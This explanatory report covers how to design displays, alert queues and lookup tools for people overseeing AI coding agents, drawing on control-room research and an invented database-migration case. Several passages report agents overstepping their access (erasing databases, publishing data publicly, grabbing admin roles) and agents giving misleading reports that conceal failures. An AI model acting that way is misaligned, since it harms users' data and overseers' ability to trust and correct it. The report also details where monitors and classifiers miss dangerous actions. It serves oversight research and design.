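# Designing displays for overseeing AI agents: permanent shared views, alerts and lookup tools

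## What overseers of AI agents do and how displays inform them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, over many steps, towards a goal that someone gave it. For example, a coding agent reads a company's program files, edits some of them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again, without anyone typing in between. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) uses much the same definition and excludes tools that only auto-complete code. An overseer is a person responsible for noticing and stopping harmful or mistaken agent actions.

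Overseers usually learn what AI agents are doing when something interrupts them, such as a permission request or an alarm, or when they look in a log. Air traffic controllers and control-room crews have also long had a view of the whole situation that stays up all day and that the whole team can see. A similar view could plausibly help overseers of AI agents see trouble coming, but most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

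### What an overseer can do

An overseer who notices something has roughly four options: stop the agent, give it a new instruction, refuse an action it has asked permission to take, or ask the agent or a colleague a question before doing any of these. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into monitoring and intervening and set conditions for both. Monitoring works only if the relevant cue is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires the authority and skill to act, and it must come early enough to work, for example before the agent takes an irreversible step.

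In Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg distinguishes human approval of AI output ("human in the loop") from monitoring with the possibility of intervening ("human on the loop"). An approval prompt puts the overseer in the loop, since a person must allow or refuse the agent's action before it runs. Overseers may come to accept these prompts by habit, and no prompt appears for actions the agent already has permission to take.

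Oversight also includes work done before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers and identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and all used agents regularly, so the list describes early adopters. Displays mainly help overseers watch the agent run, but overseers can also compare its behaviour with the limits and plans set earlier.

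The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to supply interface tools that let people monitor the system, notice anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, does not prescribe any particular kind of display. The National Law Review reports that, after an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure. They apply from 2 August 2028 to the remaining systems, which are built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

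### Why one person follows several agents

Developers usually run several agents at once because an agent can take many minutes to finish a task, and they start another while they wait. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft who regularly run agents side by side, and found that idle time consistently prompted them to do so. Eight of the 14 typically ran three sessions at once. The most each person had run ranged from three to eight, except for one who handed small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. The team recruited people who already had this habit, so the figures describe practised users and are weak evidence about developers in general.

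The number of agents per engineer is rising. An article about a team at Amazon Web Services is headlined *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026). That figure counts the agents running, which may be many more than anyone can follow.

People already struggle to follow much smaller numbers of agents. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was working on which feature. Groth (2026), in *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, describes trying to remember which agent was working on which part of the code so that two agents would not do overlapping work. Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, writes that a colleague can have seven agent terminals open at once. He thinks the arrangement works but is a remarkably poor interface, because nobody can see how a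 decision in one terminal affects the work in another.

### Twelve agents and a payments database

In an invented example, a company is moving its payments database to a new system, which takes eight hours. Twelve coding agents do the work and three overseers follow them. The agents have separate tasks but share a live database, a set of backups and a budget of computing time. Agent 3 has a plan for undoing the move if the new database malfunctions, and that plan depends on the old tables. In the fifth hour, agent 7 schedules the deletion of those tables, which it has permission to do. The deletion runs 20 minutes later, and after that nobody can reverse it.

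Agent 7's plan conflicts with agent 3's, but nothing looks wrong in agent 7's work alone. Payments may well keep running after the deletion, so the team might discover the loss only when the move fails and someone tries to use agent 3's plan. Lead time is the time between the first visible sign of a problem and the point when nobody can prevent it. Here it is 20 minutes if the scheduling is the first sign. It would be longer if agent 7 had listed the clean-up in its plan that morning and an overseer could see the plan.

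The case is plausible, since Dhanorkar and colleagues mention production incidents in which an agent made by the company Replit erased databases. The three overseers could not protect themselves by reading everything. Long and colleagues cite a measurement that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, while an adult reads about 5. If all twelve agents wrote without pause, they would write roughly 75 to 105 times faster than one person can read, and 25 to 35 times faster than three people can.

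### Three ways of informing the overseers

An alert-driven display notifies the overseer when a rule or detector fires, usually by adding an item to a queue. For the payments move, the queue could be a browser window listing the newest items first: agent 5 has failed the same test three times, agent 9 requests permission to open a network connection, and the compute budget has passed 80 per cent. Approval prompts often arrive in the same queue. Agent 7's deletion would appear only if somebody had thought to write a rule for it, and a rule that checks permissions would not fire.

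A query-based tool shows information only when the overseer asks for it. It can be a search box over the agents' traces (the records of their steps, tool calls and stated reasons) or a chat window for questioning an agent. The scheduled deletion would be in agent 7's trace from the minute it happened. An overseer who searched for deletions would find it at once, but she would need a reason to search during those 20 minutes.

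A permanent display keeps agent activity visible without anyone having to open it, and a shared display is one that several people see at once and can refer to together. A large wall screen could be both. Time could run from left to right on the screen, with a row for each group of tables. Agent 3's undo plan would appear as a bar along the old tables' row, extending to the end of the eighth hour. When agent 7 scheduled the deletion, a mark would appear on the same row, 20 minutes ahead of the present and in the middle of the bar. A display can also have just one of these properties. A second monitor on one overseer's desk is permanent but private. A log that the three overseers open on a video call is shared only during the call.

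Real products combine permanent views, alerts and lookup tools. Zellij (2026), a terminal program, offers one screen for many coding agents, along with desktop notifications and an inbox. Groth put coloured circles in the titles of his agents' threads in a sidebar: green for work ready for his decision, yellow for an agent that needed input and red for one that was stuck. This gave him a permanent personal display of what an alert queue would hold. He has since dropped the circles. ParallelPilot, built by Long and colleagues, combines an always-open dashboard with a log and a way of bringing forward the sessions that need attention. When people do better with a mixed tool, it is hard to tell which part helped.

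### What it means to see trouble coming

An anticipatory judgment is a correct expectation of what will happen next, formed early enough to act on. In research on pilots and other operators, the standard framework for analyzing such judgments is Mica Endsley's 1995 definition of situation awareness, which IEEE's *Situational Awareness* restates. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their likely future status.

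In the payments case, perception means noticing that agent 7 has scheduled tables for deletion. Comprehension means knowing that agent 3's undo plan needs those tables, and projection means expecting that in 20 minutes the team will be unable to undo its changes. The remedy depends on which level the overseer fails to reach. Someone who never saw the deletion may need a more prominent mark, whereas someone who mistook it for routine tidying needs a view of the link to agent 3. Overseers also need to reach all three levels of situation awareness in time, since working this out after 21 minutes leaves no time to act.

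### How a cockpit "remembers"

The knowledge behind a good projection can be spread across several people and tools. Distributed cognition is the study of thinking as something that people and their tools do together. *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations* (Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Edwin Hutchins's studies of ships and airline cockpits. On a ship, one crew member records positions in a logbook and another uses the entries to adjust the navigational tools. Hutchins argues that navigation happens across the people, the book and the instruments, so studying only the crew's minds would miss much of it.

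Hutchins's best-known example concerns landing speeds. As an airliner slows down to land, the crew must extend flaps and slats, movable surfaces that reshape the wing to maintain enough lift. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed, which varies with the aircraft's weight. *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) follows the crew of an MD-80, a mid-sized jet. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while there is still little to do, one pilot reads the aircraft's weight off a panel and finds the matching card in a printed booklet. The card for 122,000 pounds gives 227 knots with flaps and slats retracted, 177 with the slats out, and so on down to 128 for landing with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot posts the card where both can see it. Each pilot then marks the main speeds on their own airspeed dial by sliding small pointers, called speed bugs, along its rim.

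Ten to fifteen minutes later the aircraft begins to slow, and nobody has to recall a number. The pilot who is flying calls for the next wing setting as the needle falls towards a bug. Hutchins concludes that the bugs replace recall with an easier task, judging whether a needle is near a mark, without changing the pilots' own memories. Remembering becomes a property of the cockpit as a whole. Another pointer marks the target speed for the final approach, and its base is about ten knots wide. Pilots found that they could check whether they were within five knots of the target by seeing whether the needle pointed at any part of the base, a use the designers had not planned.

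The posted card also makes errors easier to catch, because it lists the weight as well as the speeds and normally sits a few inches below the panel that shows the aircraft's actual weight. Either pilot can notice a mismatch at any time.

Hutchins had observed crews on more than 100 flights, and his description of how the parts fit together is convincing. But he calls it "somewhat stylized", and it is not an experiment, since he does not compare crews who have bugs and a posted card with crews who lack them. A later paper, *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, says his approach improves on studying individual pilots but still falls short of describing the cockpit. His case also differs from the payments move because a landing crew knows well in advance which few numbers will matter, whereas none of the three overseers knows in the first hour that the old tables will matter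 in the fifth.

### Permanence, sharing and drawing

The card and the bugs stay in view, both pilots can see them, and the bugs turn numbers into positions on a dial. Like these three advantages, the three claims in the case for permanent shared displays of AI agents are separate, and any of them could be true without the others. No known study has directly compared alert-driven, query-based and permanent shared displays for AI agents.

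The argument for a permanent view is that it reduces the time and effort needed to get a piece of information. An overseer who has to open a log and write a search will seldom do it, and mostly for things she already suspects. With a permanent view, she only has to glance at it. But Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. If all three overseers have stopped looking at the wall by the fifth hour, the mark on the old tables' row is no more useful than the entry in agent 7's trace.

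A shared display should help when overseers know different things. One may point out the deletion, and another, who spent the morning on agent 3's undo plan, can explain why it is worrying. Sharing could also hurt, since each overseer may assume that someone else is watching. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when documenting oversight roles in a hiring case with only two designated overseers.

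The same facts are easier or harder to act on depending on how the designer lays them out. Ecological interface design, a method that shows the limits and relations of the work itself on the display, is based on this claim. A wall screen with twelve traces scrolling side by side would be permanent and shared, but probably close to useless. In the payments case, the conflict is easy to see because the deletion and the undo plan appear on one row. A designer had to decide, before the move began, that each group of tables should have a row.

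## Measuring whether an approval or alarm queue still catches faults

A team that already works from a queue of approval prompts and alarms should find out how well the queue catches faults before building anything else. It should measure the number of items per hour, the share that overseers approve, the time they spend on each item, and the share of planted faults they catch early and late in a shift. A planted fault is a harmless problem added to the work to test whether overseers notice it.

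Suppose the twelve agents on the payments move raise 960 items in eight hours, and 2 of these are dangerous. If the three overseers split the queue evenly and do nothing else, each has 40 items an hour, or 90 seconds per item. People often take far less. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people each allowed or refused 18 actions by a simulated assistant. They took 142 seconds on average for all 18, or about 8 seconds per action. That may be plenty of time to judge a request to read a file, but it is too short to check a deletion against another agent's undo plan.

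The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect and the least useful for judging how carefully people review. In the payments queue, 958 of the 960 items are harmless, so a perfect overseer would approve 99.8% of the queue, only 0.2 percentage points less than someone who approved everything without reading it.

Asking overseers how carefully they read is not much better. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests: 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher.

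Planting faults in the queue directly measures how often overseers catch them, but a few planted faults give only a rough estimate. If overseers catch one of ten, their true catch rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the team will probably have to pool several weeks of results.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger planted-fault test. Anthropic published the test in August, when it announced that Claude Code, its coding agent, would by default replace most approval prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action. Anthropic therefore had a commercial interest in the result.

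A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the normal one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. A person clicking through the same stream of prompts therefore adds almost nothing as a second check, although someone who saw only a few prompts a day might do better.

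Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Some drop is expected, because attention tends to decline during long monitoring tasks. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and the testers who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low refusal rate, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

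The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they take more care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Anthropic also examined sessions from real use in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the classifier. These data are harder to interpret because users choose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

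Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in the test with 1,053 people, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Nobody compared the prompts with a permanent display, so the prompts' poor result doesn't show that a wall screen would do better.

In ordinary use, users approve 97% of permission prompts for single commands, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan may give them enough context to form an opinion, but it may also just contain more to disagree with, and many rejections probably have nothing to do with danger. People can also defer to an agent on larger questions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) randomly assigned a coding agent to favour one option in a statistical analysis, and the 50 professional analysts working with it went along 86% of the time. The payments team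 would still do well to review plans closely, since agent 7 could have listed its clean-up in a plan hours before scheduling the deletion.

Many actions never reach a prompt. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, for example by deleting them or leaking passwords. They judged that user review contributed to 105 cases. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little. For instance, a prompt to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Prompts that spell out consequences might help, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a trial of such prompts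 with 80 volunteers. Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures, so they cannot show how often approval fails, but they give the payments team a reason to count the actions that skip its queue as well as those that enter it.

### Fewer prompts, more approvals

People can do much better than 13.6%. The 34 participants in Yan's study who ruled on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task they had given the assistant, such as reading private messages. They still allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

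Conditions were much easier than in the payments queue. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, whereas a payments overseer would meet one dangerous item in 480. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the study took about 11 minutes. The participants also worked outside the software industry and supervised everyday tasks such as booking travel. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the two studies.

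Yan tested one way to reduce approval fatigue by sending people fewer prompts. Another 35 participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every request.

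Most of the failures came from the participants' own decisions during the task. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the overreach that reached them, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every action. The comparison is imperfect because the participants' own rules determined which actions they saw, and Yan recruited some of them after the initial random assignment had ended. Still, it is evidence against assuming that people will read a shorter queue more closely. Participants' ratings of control did not differ reliably between the designs, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem. A team that shortens its queue should repeat the planted-fault test afterwards.

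### Why most alarms are false

A detector can also shorten the queue by picking out the suspicious items. Suppose the payments team installs one that flags 90% of dangerous items and 5% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 1.8 of the 2 dangerous items and 47.9 of the 958 harmless ones, so the overseers get about 50 alarms in eight hours, of which 3.6% are real.

If p is the share of items that are dangerous, d the share of dangerous items that the detector flags and f the share of harmless items that it flags, the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). Here p is about 0.002. With danger this rare, lowering f can raise the share of real alarms much more than raising d can. Flagging every dangerous item would raise it only from 3.6% to 4%, while cutting f from 5% to 0.4% would raise it to 32%.

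A false-alarm rate that low is achievable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives test results for an earlier version of its classifier. The classifier's fast filter flags anything that looks risky, and a slower step then reasons about the flagged actions and releases most of them. The table applies those results to the payments queue, assuming the detector catches or misses each of the two dangerous items independently.

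| Detector | Dangerous items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Alarms in eight hours | Share of alarms that are real | Chance of missing at least one dangerous item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector | 90% | 5% | 50 | 3.6% | 19% |
| Anthropic, fast filter only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 83 | 2.2% | 13% |
| Anthropic, both steps | 83% | 0.4% | 5 or 6 | 30% | 31% |

The slower step makes each alarm far more likely to be correct, but it also increases misses. The miss rate for the two steps combined is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is based on 10,000 actions from Anthropic staff's own work, and the classifier might flag other companies' agents more often.

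Agent 7's deletion would be an especially hard case. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented to it. Agent 7 does have permission to delete tables. The classifier also receives only the user's messages and the agent's own tool calls, so its input would probably not include agent 3's undo plan. A detector that catches 90% of dangerous items on average can still miss nearly every conflict between two agents.

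### Alarm floods

The arithmetic gives a daily average, but alarms tend to arrive in bursts. In a chemical plant or power station, engineers usually set each alarm to go off when one measurement passes its limit, so a single fault can set off dozens of alarms within minutes. Even if every alarm is correct, the operators have to work out what the alarms have in common while new ones keep arriving.

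At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident. A presidential commission found that the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed.

The 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had similar features. Lightning ignited escaping vapour, and the plant's processes became unstable. The EU's Joint Research Centre found that an outlet valve had stuck closed without the operators knowing, that too many alarms overwhelmed them, and that the layout of their screens made the cause hard to understand. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, reports that the control system showed the valve as open and that the screens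 lacked the necessary overviews of the process. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms. In both accidents the operators needed to know the position of one valve, and the many alarms did not help them find it out.

Agents that share a database could produce a flood in much the same way. If the payments database stalled for five minutes, all twelve agents might fail their tests, try again and ask permission for a workaround. That could add 40 items with the same cause to the queue, and an item about the old tables could easily be mixed in with them.

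One lesson in the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven incident summary 24 Jul 94* is to limit alarms to a number that the operator can effectively monitor. EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems from an association of industrial equipment users, gives figures for each operator. In steady running, fewer than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. After a major upset, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes, but more than 100 is definitely excessive.

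With 960 items in eight hours, each payments overseer gets one every 90 seconds, far above the acceptable rate. The invented detector would reduce this to one alarm every 29 minutes for each overseer. That is well within the guidance, even though 96% of the alarms would be false, so the team needs to track the share of alarms that are real as well as their rate. The EEMUA figures are only a starting point for overseeing agents, because they come from process plants and an agent's request may take much longer to judge than a pressure alarm.

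### Entering late and without context

In management by exception, a person leaves routine work to a machine and steps in only when something unusual happens. For *To Intervene or Not to Intervene* (1999), Sidney Dekker and David Woods gave air traffic controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers imagined incidents from a future system in which aircraft would mostly choose their own routes. Controllers who stepped in early had little evidence to justify restricting anyone, but if they waited for the evidence, the problem was already well under way and they had little time to solve it. Because the system did not yet exist, the exercise can show how this difficulty arises but not how often it would occur.

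An alarm about agent 7's deletion would put an overseer in a similar position. Suppose the alarm waits five minutes behind other items, leaving 15 of the original 20 minutes. She must find out what the tables contain, which agents still need them and what agent 3 has planned. She could stop the deletion immediately, knowing that nearly all the day's alarms are false, or keep reading and risk running out of time. Pausing a deletion is usually less disruptive than rerouting an aircraft, so the choice may well be easier for people overseeing coding agents. But if each pause delays the move, overseers will be under pressure to stop pausing things.

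Experienced users of coding agents are moving towards management by exception. Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%. (A turn is the agent's work between starting and stopping.) Anthropic thinks these users have changed how they oversee the agent, and that good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

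The rise in interruptions is encouraging but doesn't establish that users are in that position. Some of the increase is probably automatic, because users who approve every step can stop the agent by refusing and seldom need to interrupt it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, says that even experienced users let more than 90% of work steps proceed without intervening. Their most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed at 17% by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions users stopped in time or how many they missed.

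In separate data from *SWE-chat* (2026), Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked with the agent. They pushed back on the agent's finished work much more often, after about 46% of prompts. Correcting an agent afterwards works well for code, which a developer can revise, but it would not help the payments team once the old tables were gone.

### Which faults suit a queue

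A queue works well for faults that are known in advance, clearly defined and urgent. For example, a designer can write a rule that detects when an agent sends a password to a public website, and the overseer needs almost no context to know what to do. For such a fault, interrupting the overseer is much better than hoping she will glance at a screen in time.

Software can often handle these cases without calling anyone. Anthropic describes three actions that its classifier blocked inside the company. One agent, unable to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to shut down many processes and had queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, tried to use a role with full administrative control. A reviewer could recognise each problem from only the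 request and the action, without knowing what other agents were doing.

Automatic review also has drawbacks. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents and found that many made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offered little transparency or control. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the classifier is better than constant approval, but notes that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August test. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material that an agent reads.

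Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, such as the payments move. The advice is reasonable because the classifier can miss things, but it leaves the most dangerous decisions to people, who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Human review will be worthwhile here only if it is very different from clicking through prompts.

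The payments team could start by blocking clearly defined faults automatically and reserving human approval for irreversible changes to shared tables. It should then plant two kinds of fault in the queue: an obviously destructive command, and an ordinary-looking deletion that conflicts with another agent's plan. If overseers catch the command but miss the conflict, reading each item more carefully is unlikely to help, because the information they need is in the other agent's work.

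## Listing what overseers must see coming

A team will do better if, before drawing its display, it lists the events that its overseers need to foresee, with the earliest sign of each and the time left once that sign appears. If it drew the display first, it would probably include whatever its logs already contain, such as each agent's status, test results and spending. On the payments move, agent 7's status would look healthy right through the deletion. The team can find the events to list by interviewing experienced overseers, watching them work and analysing the work itself.

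### What developers look at now

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues asked developers what they did before, during and after an agent's run. The answers suggest what a team will hear when it asks. Before a run, developers wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete and split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. They talked most about reviewing the finished work, and one reported reading and approving every line.

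The interviewees rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and those who spotted trouble during a run relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run or conversation. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small, since an agent that finishes quickly is easy to check afterwards. An eight-hour database move takes much longer, so the interviews are weak evidence that its overseers could do without live monitoring. But those overseers may well have no habit of watching, and the designer shouldn't assume one.

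The developers took four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. An overseer who took all four could miss Agent 7's deletion. The agent's plan lists a clean-up, and it carries one out. The tests pass because they check only the new database, the log entry looks routine, and an overseer who doesn't know the database would have no reason to object.

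The researchers consider the shortcuts necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. Designers can also use the shortcuts to predict where people will look anyway. If overseers will read plans and skip the individual steps, the display could mark where a step departs from its plan or where two plans conflict.

### How nuclear operators monitor a plant

In *Finishing the Interface Design*, Roth describes a field study that she, Randall Mumaw, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns did of operators at two Canadian nuclear plants. One plant had an older control room with almost entirely analogue instruments, and the other had a somewhat more computerised one. The researchers concluded that monitoring a plant in normal operation is closer to problem solving than to the vigilance task people often assume it is, in which someone waits for a rare signal.

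The reason is that even a healthy plant always has some component missing, broken or under repair, according to the summary of this research in *A Survey and Comparison of Human Monitoring of Complex Networks* (Su and Yurcik, 2005). The same alarm could mean that a part had failed or that a technician was working on it, so operators needed to know what was going on in the plant before they could interpret a reading. They learned this from the previous shift, logs covering the past several weeks, colleagues out in the plant and their own walks through it.

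Operators also changed their equipment, which Roth calls "finishing the design". They reduced meaningless changes on their displays, made important information stand out and created indicators and alarms that the designers had not provided. Some left themselves physical or visual reminders.

In *How do operators monitor a complex, dynamic work domain?*, Vicente, Roth and Mumaw (2001) repeated the observations in a newer, computer-based control room, watching 11 operators for about 88 hours. The operators used many of the same strategies as those in the older rooms but mostly carried them out through different actions. It therefore makes sense for designers to record what an overseer is trying to find out, because the window she opens to find it may not exist in the next version of the software.

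These observational studies of trained professionals show that operators adapt their displays, but not that the operators who adapt them most catch more faults. The payments team can still apply the finding with little effort. Someone can sit beside each overseer for a shift and note everything she looks up without being prompted and every aid she has made for herself, since each aid points to something the existing tools lack. Groth's coloured circles were one such aid. Others might be a saved search for deletions or a handwritten list of which agent is using which tables.

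### From near misses to early signs

Interviews work best when they start from a particular incident, because general questions such as "what do you need to see?" tend to produce wish lists. The interviewer can ask an overseer to choose a case in which an agent nearly did harm, then rebuild the timeline with her from the agent's trace. At each point, the interviewer asks what she could see, what she expected to happen next and what she would have done differently with more information.

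Asking how things generally go wrong also helps. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes a field study of eight operators who run petrochemical plants from control panels. The researchers had defined a mental model as a person's understanding of how something works, but after the study they widened the definition to include how the system fails and which workarounds people use. Someone who can explain how a coding agent works may still not know that it tends to tidy up files it classifies as unused.

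For each event, the team then works backwards to the earliest sign. Hindsight can make a poor sign look obvious, as the scheduled deletion does once everyone knows that agent 7 destroyed the undo plan. If the twelve agents schedule 30 deletions during the move and 29 are harmless, a scheduled deletion alone is a poor sign. A deletion of a table that another agent's plan still uses is a much better one. The team should count how often each proposed sign appears in the traces from a few uneventful days.

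Process plants keep a similar record for their alarms. According to Chemical Engineering Progress (2017), it covers the cause, the consequence, the corrective action and the time to respond. The payments team's list could begin like this, with invented times:

| Event to foresee | Earliest sign | Where the sign is | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 7 deletes tables that the undo plan needs | Agent 7 lists the clean-up in its morning plan | The plans of agents 3 and 7, read together | About 4 hours |
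| The same deletion, if the morning plan left it out | Agent 7 schedules the deletion | Agent 7's trace and agent 3's plan, read together | 20 minutes |
| The computing budget runs out before the copying ends | Spending rises faster than the share of tables copied | The totals for all twelve agents | About 2 hours |
| An agent sends a password to a public website | The agent issues the command | That agent's trace | Under a second |

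A list based on interviews leaves out near misses that nobody noticed. New agents will also fail in ways that old ones did not. The team therefore needs a second source of events that does not depend on memory.

### Five levels of the payments move

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed the abstraction hierarchy for plants such as nuclear power stations. It describes the work rather than the people doing it, at five levels: the purpose of the work, its values and priorities, the general functions that serve them, the processes that carry out those functions, and the physical or software objects involved. For anything in the hierarchy, the level below shows how it is done and the level above shows why.

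Skilled operators already think at several of these levels. Kluge (2014), in *Controlling Complex Technical Systems*, explains that an operator dealing with a failed part thinks about valve settings and steam flows. At other times the same operator has to think about the balance of mass and energy, or about plant safety and company profits. The hierarchy puts these levels on paper so that a designer can see how they connect. Here it is for the payments move:

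| Level | The whole move | Agent 7's deletion | Agent 3's undo plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Move payments to the new database without losing any | Leave the company with one database to run | Keep payments working if the new database malfunctions |
| Values and priorities | Every payment recorded exactly once; a way back until the eighth hour ends; spending within budget | Lower storage costs | A way back |
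| General functions | Copying, checking, switching over, undoing, cleaning up | Cleaning up | Undoing |
| Processes | The jobs that carry out each function | A job that deletes tables, due in 20 minutes | A job that sends payments back to the old tables, available until the eighth hour ends |
| Software objects | Old tables, new tables, backups, computing time | Old tables | Old tables |

The two agents' columns differ until the last row, where both list the old tables. An overseer who asks why those tables exist learns that agent 7 is about to remove them to save money, while agent 3 is keeping them as a fallback. The row for values and priorities then helps her decide. Until the eighth hour ends, having a fallback matters more than a small saving on storage, so the deletion should wait.

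Neither the top nor the bottom row of the table would be enough alone. The top row shows only that both agents have sensible aims, and the bottom row shows only that two jobs use the same data table. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, notes that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of one command. A user who checks only the command can also miss a problem, because a flawless command can still defeat the purpose of the work.

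The team can extend the table to all twelve agents by listing every object and, beside it, each function that depends on it. This is much less work than comparing the agents in pairs. Twelve agents make 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2) and fifty make 1,225, but the list of objects grows only when the agents touch something new. Any object that two functions need is a candidate for the display, and ecological interface design offers ways to show such links graphically.

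The second level can also expose faults that nobody thought of. In a power plant, this level includes physical laws such as conservation of mass, which requires the water entering a tank to equal the water leaving it plus any change in the amount stored. The payments move has a similar rule. If the company accepted 10,000 payments in the last hour and the databases together hold only 9,998 of them, something has gone wrong, whichever agent caused it and however it happened.

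The analogy is limited because a power plant's pipes and the physical laws that govern it, such as the conservation of mass, stay fixed. A company can change its own rules halfway through the day, and an agent may create a table in the third hour that nobody had listed. The most serious weakness is that the hierarchy contains only the dependencies somebody has stated. If agent 3 never recorded that its plan needs the old tables, the link will be missing unless an engineer who knows the database adds it.

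The team could require every agent to name the tables its plan depends on, but it would need to check the answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. The team could partly check the answers against the database's record of which agent read which table, but this would miss a dependency like agent 3's if the agent had not yet read the tables.

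### Risks that exist only between agents

Only the combination of two agents' work endangers the undo plan. Mitchell and colleagues write that this can happen when an agent fails to pass on information that another agent needs, or when the agent that needs it fails to ask. In the payments case, agent 7 could have avoided the conflict by asking whether anyone still needed the old tables.

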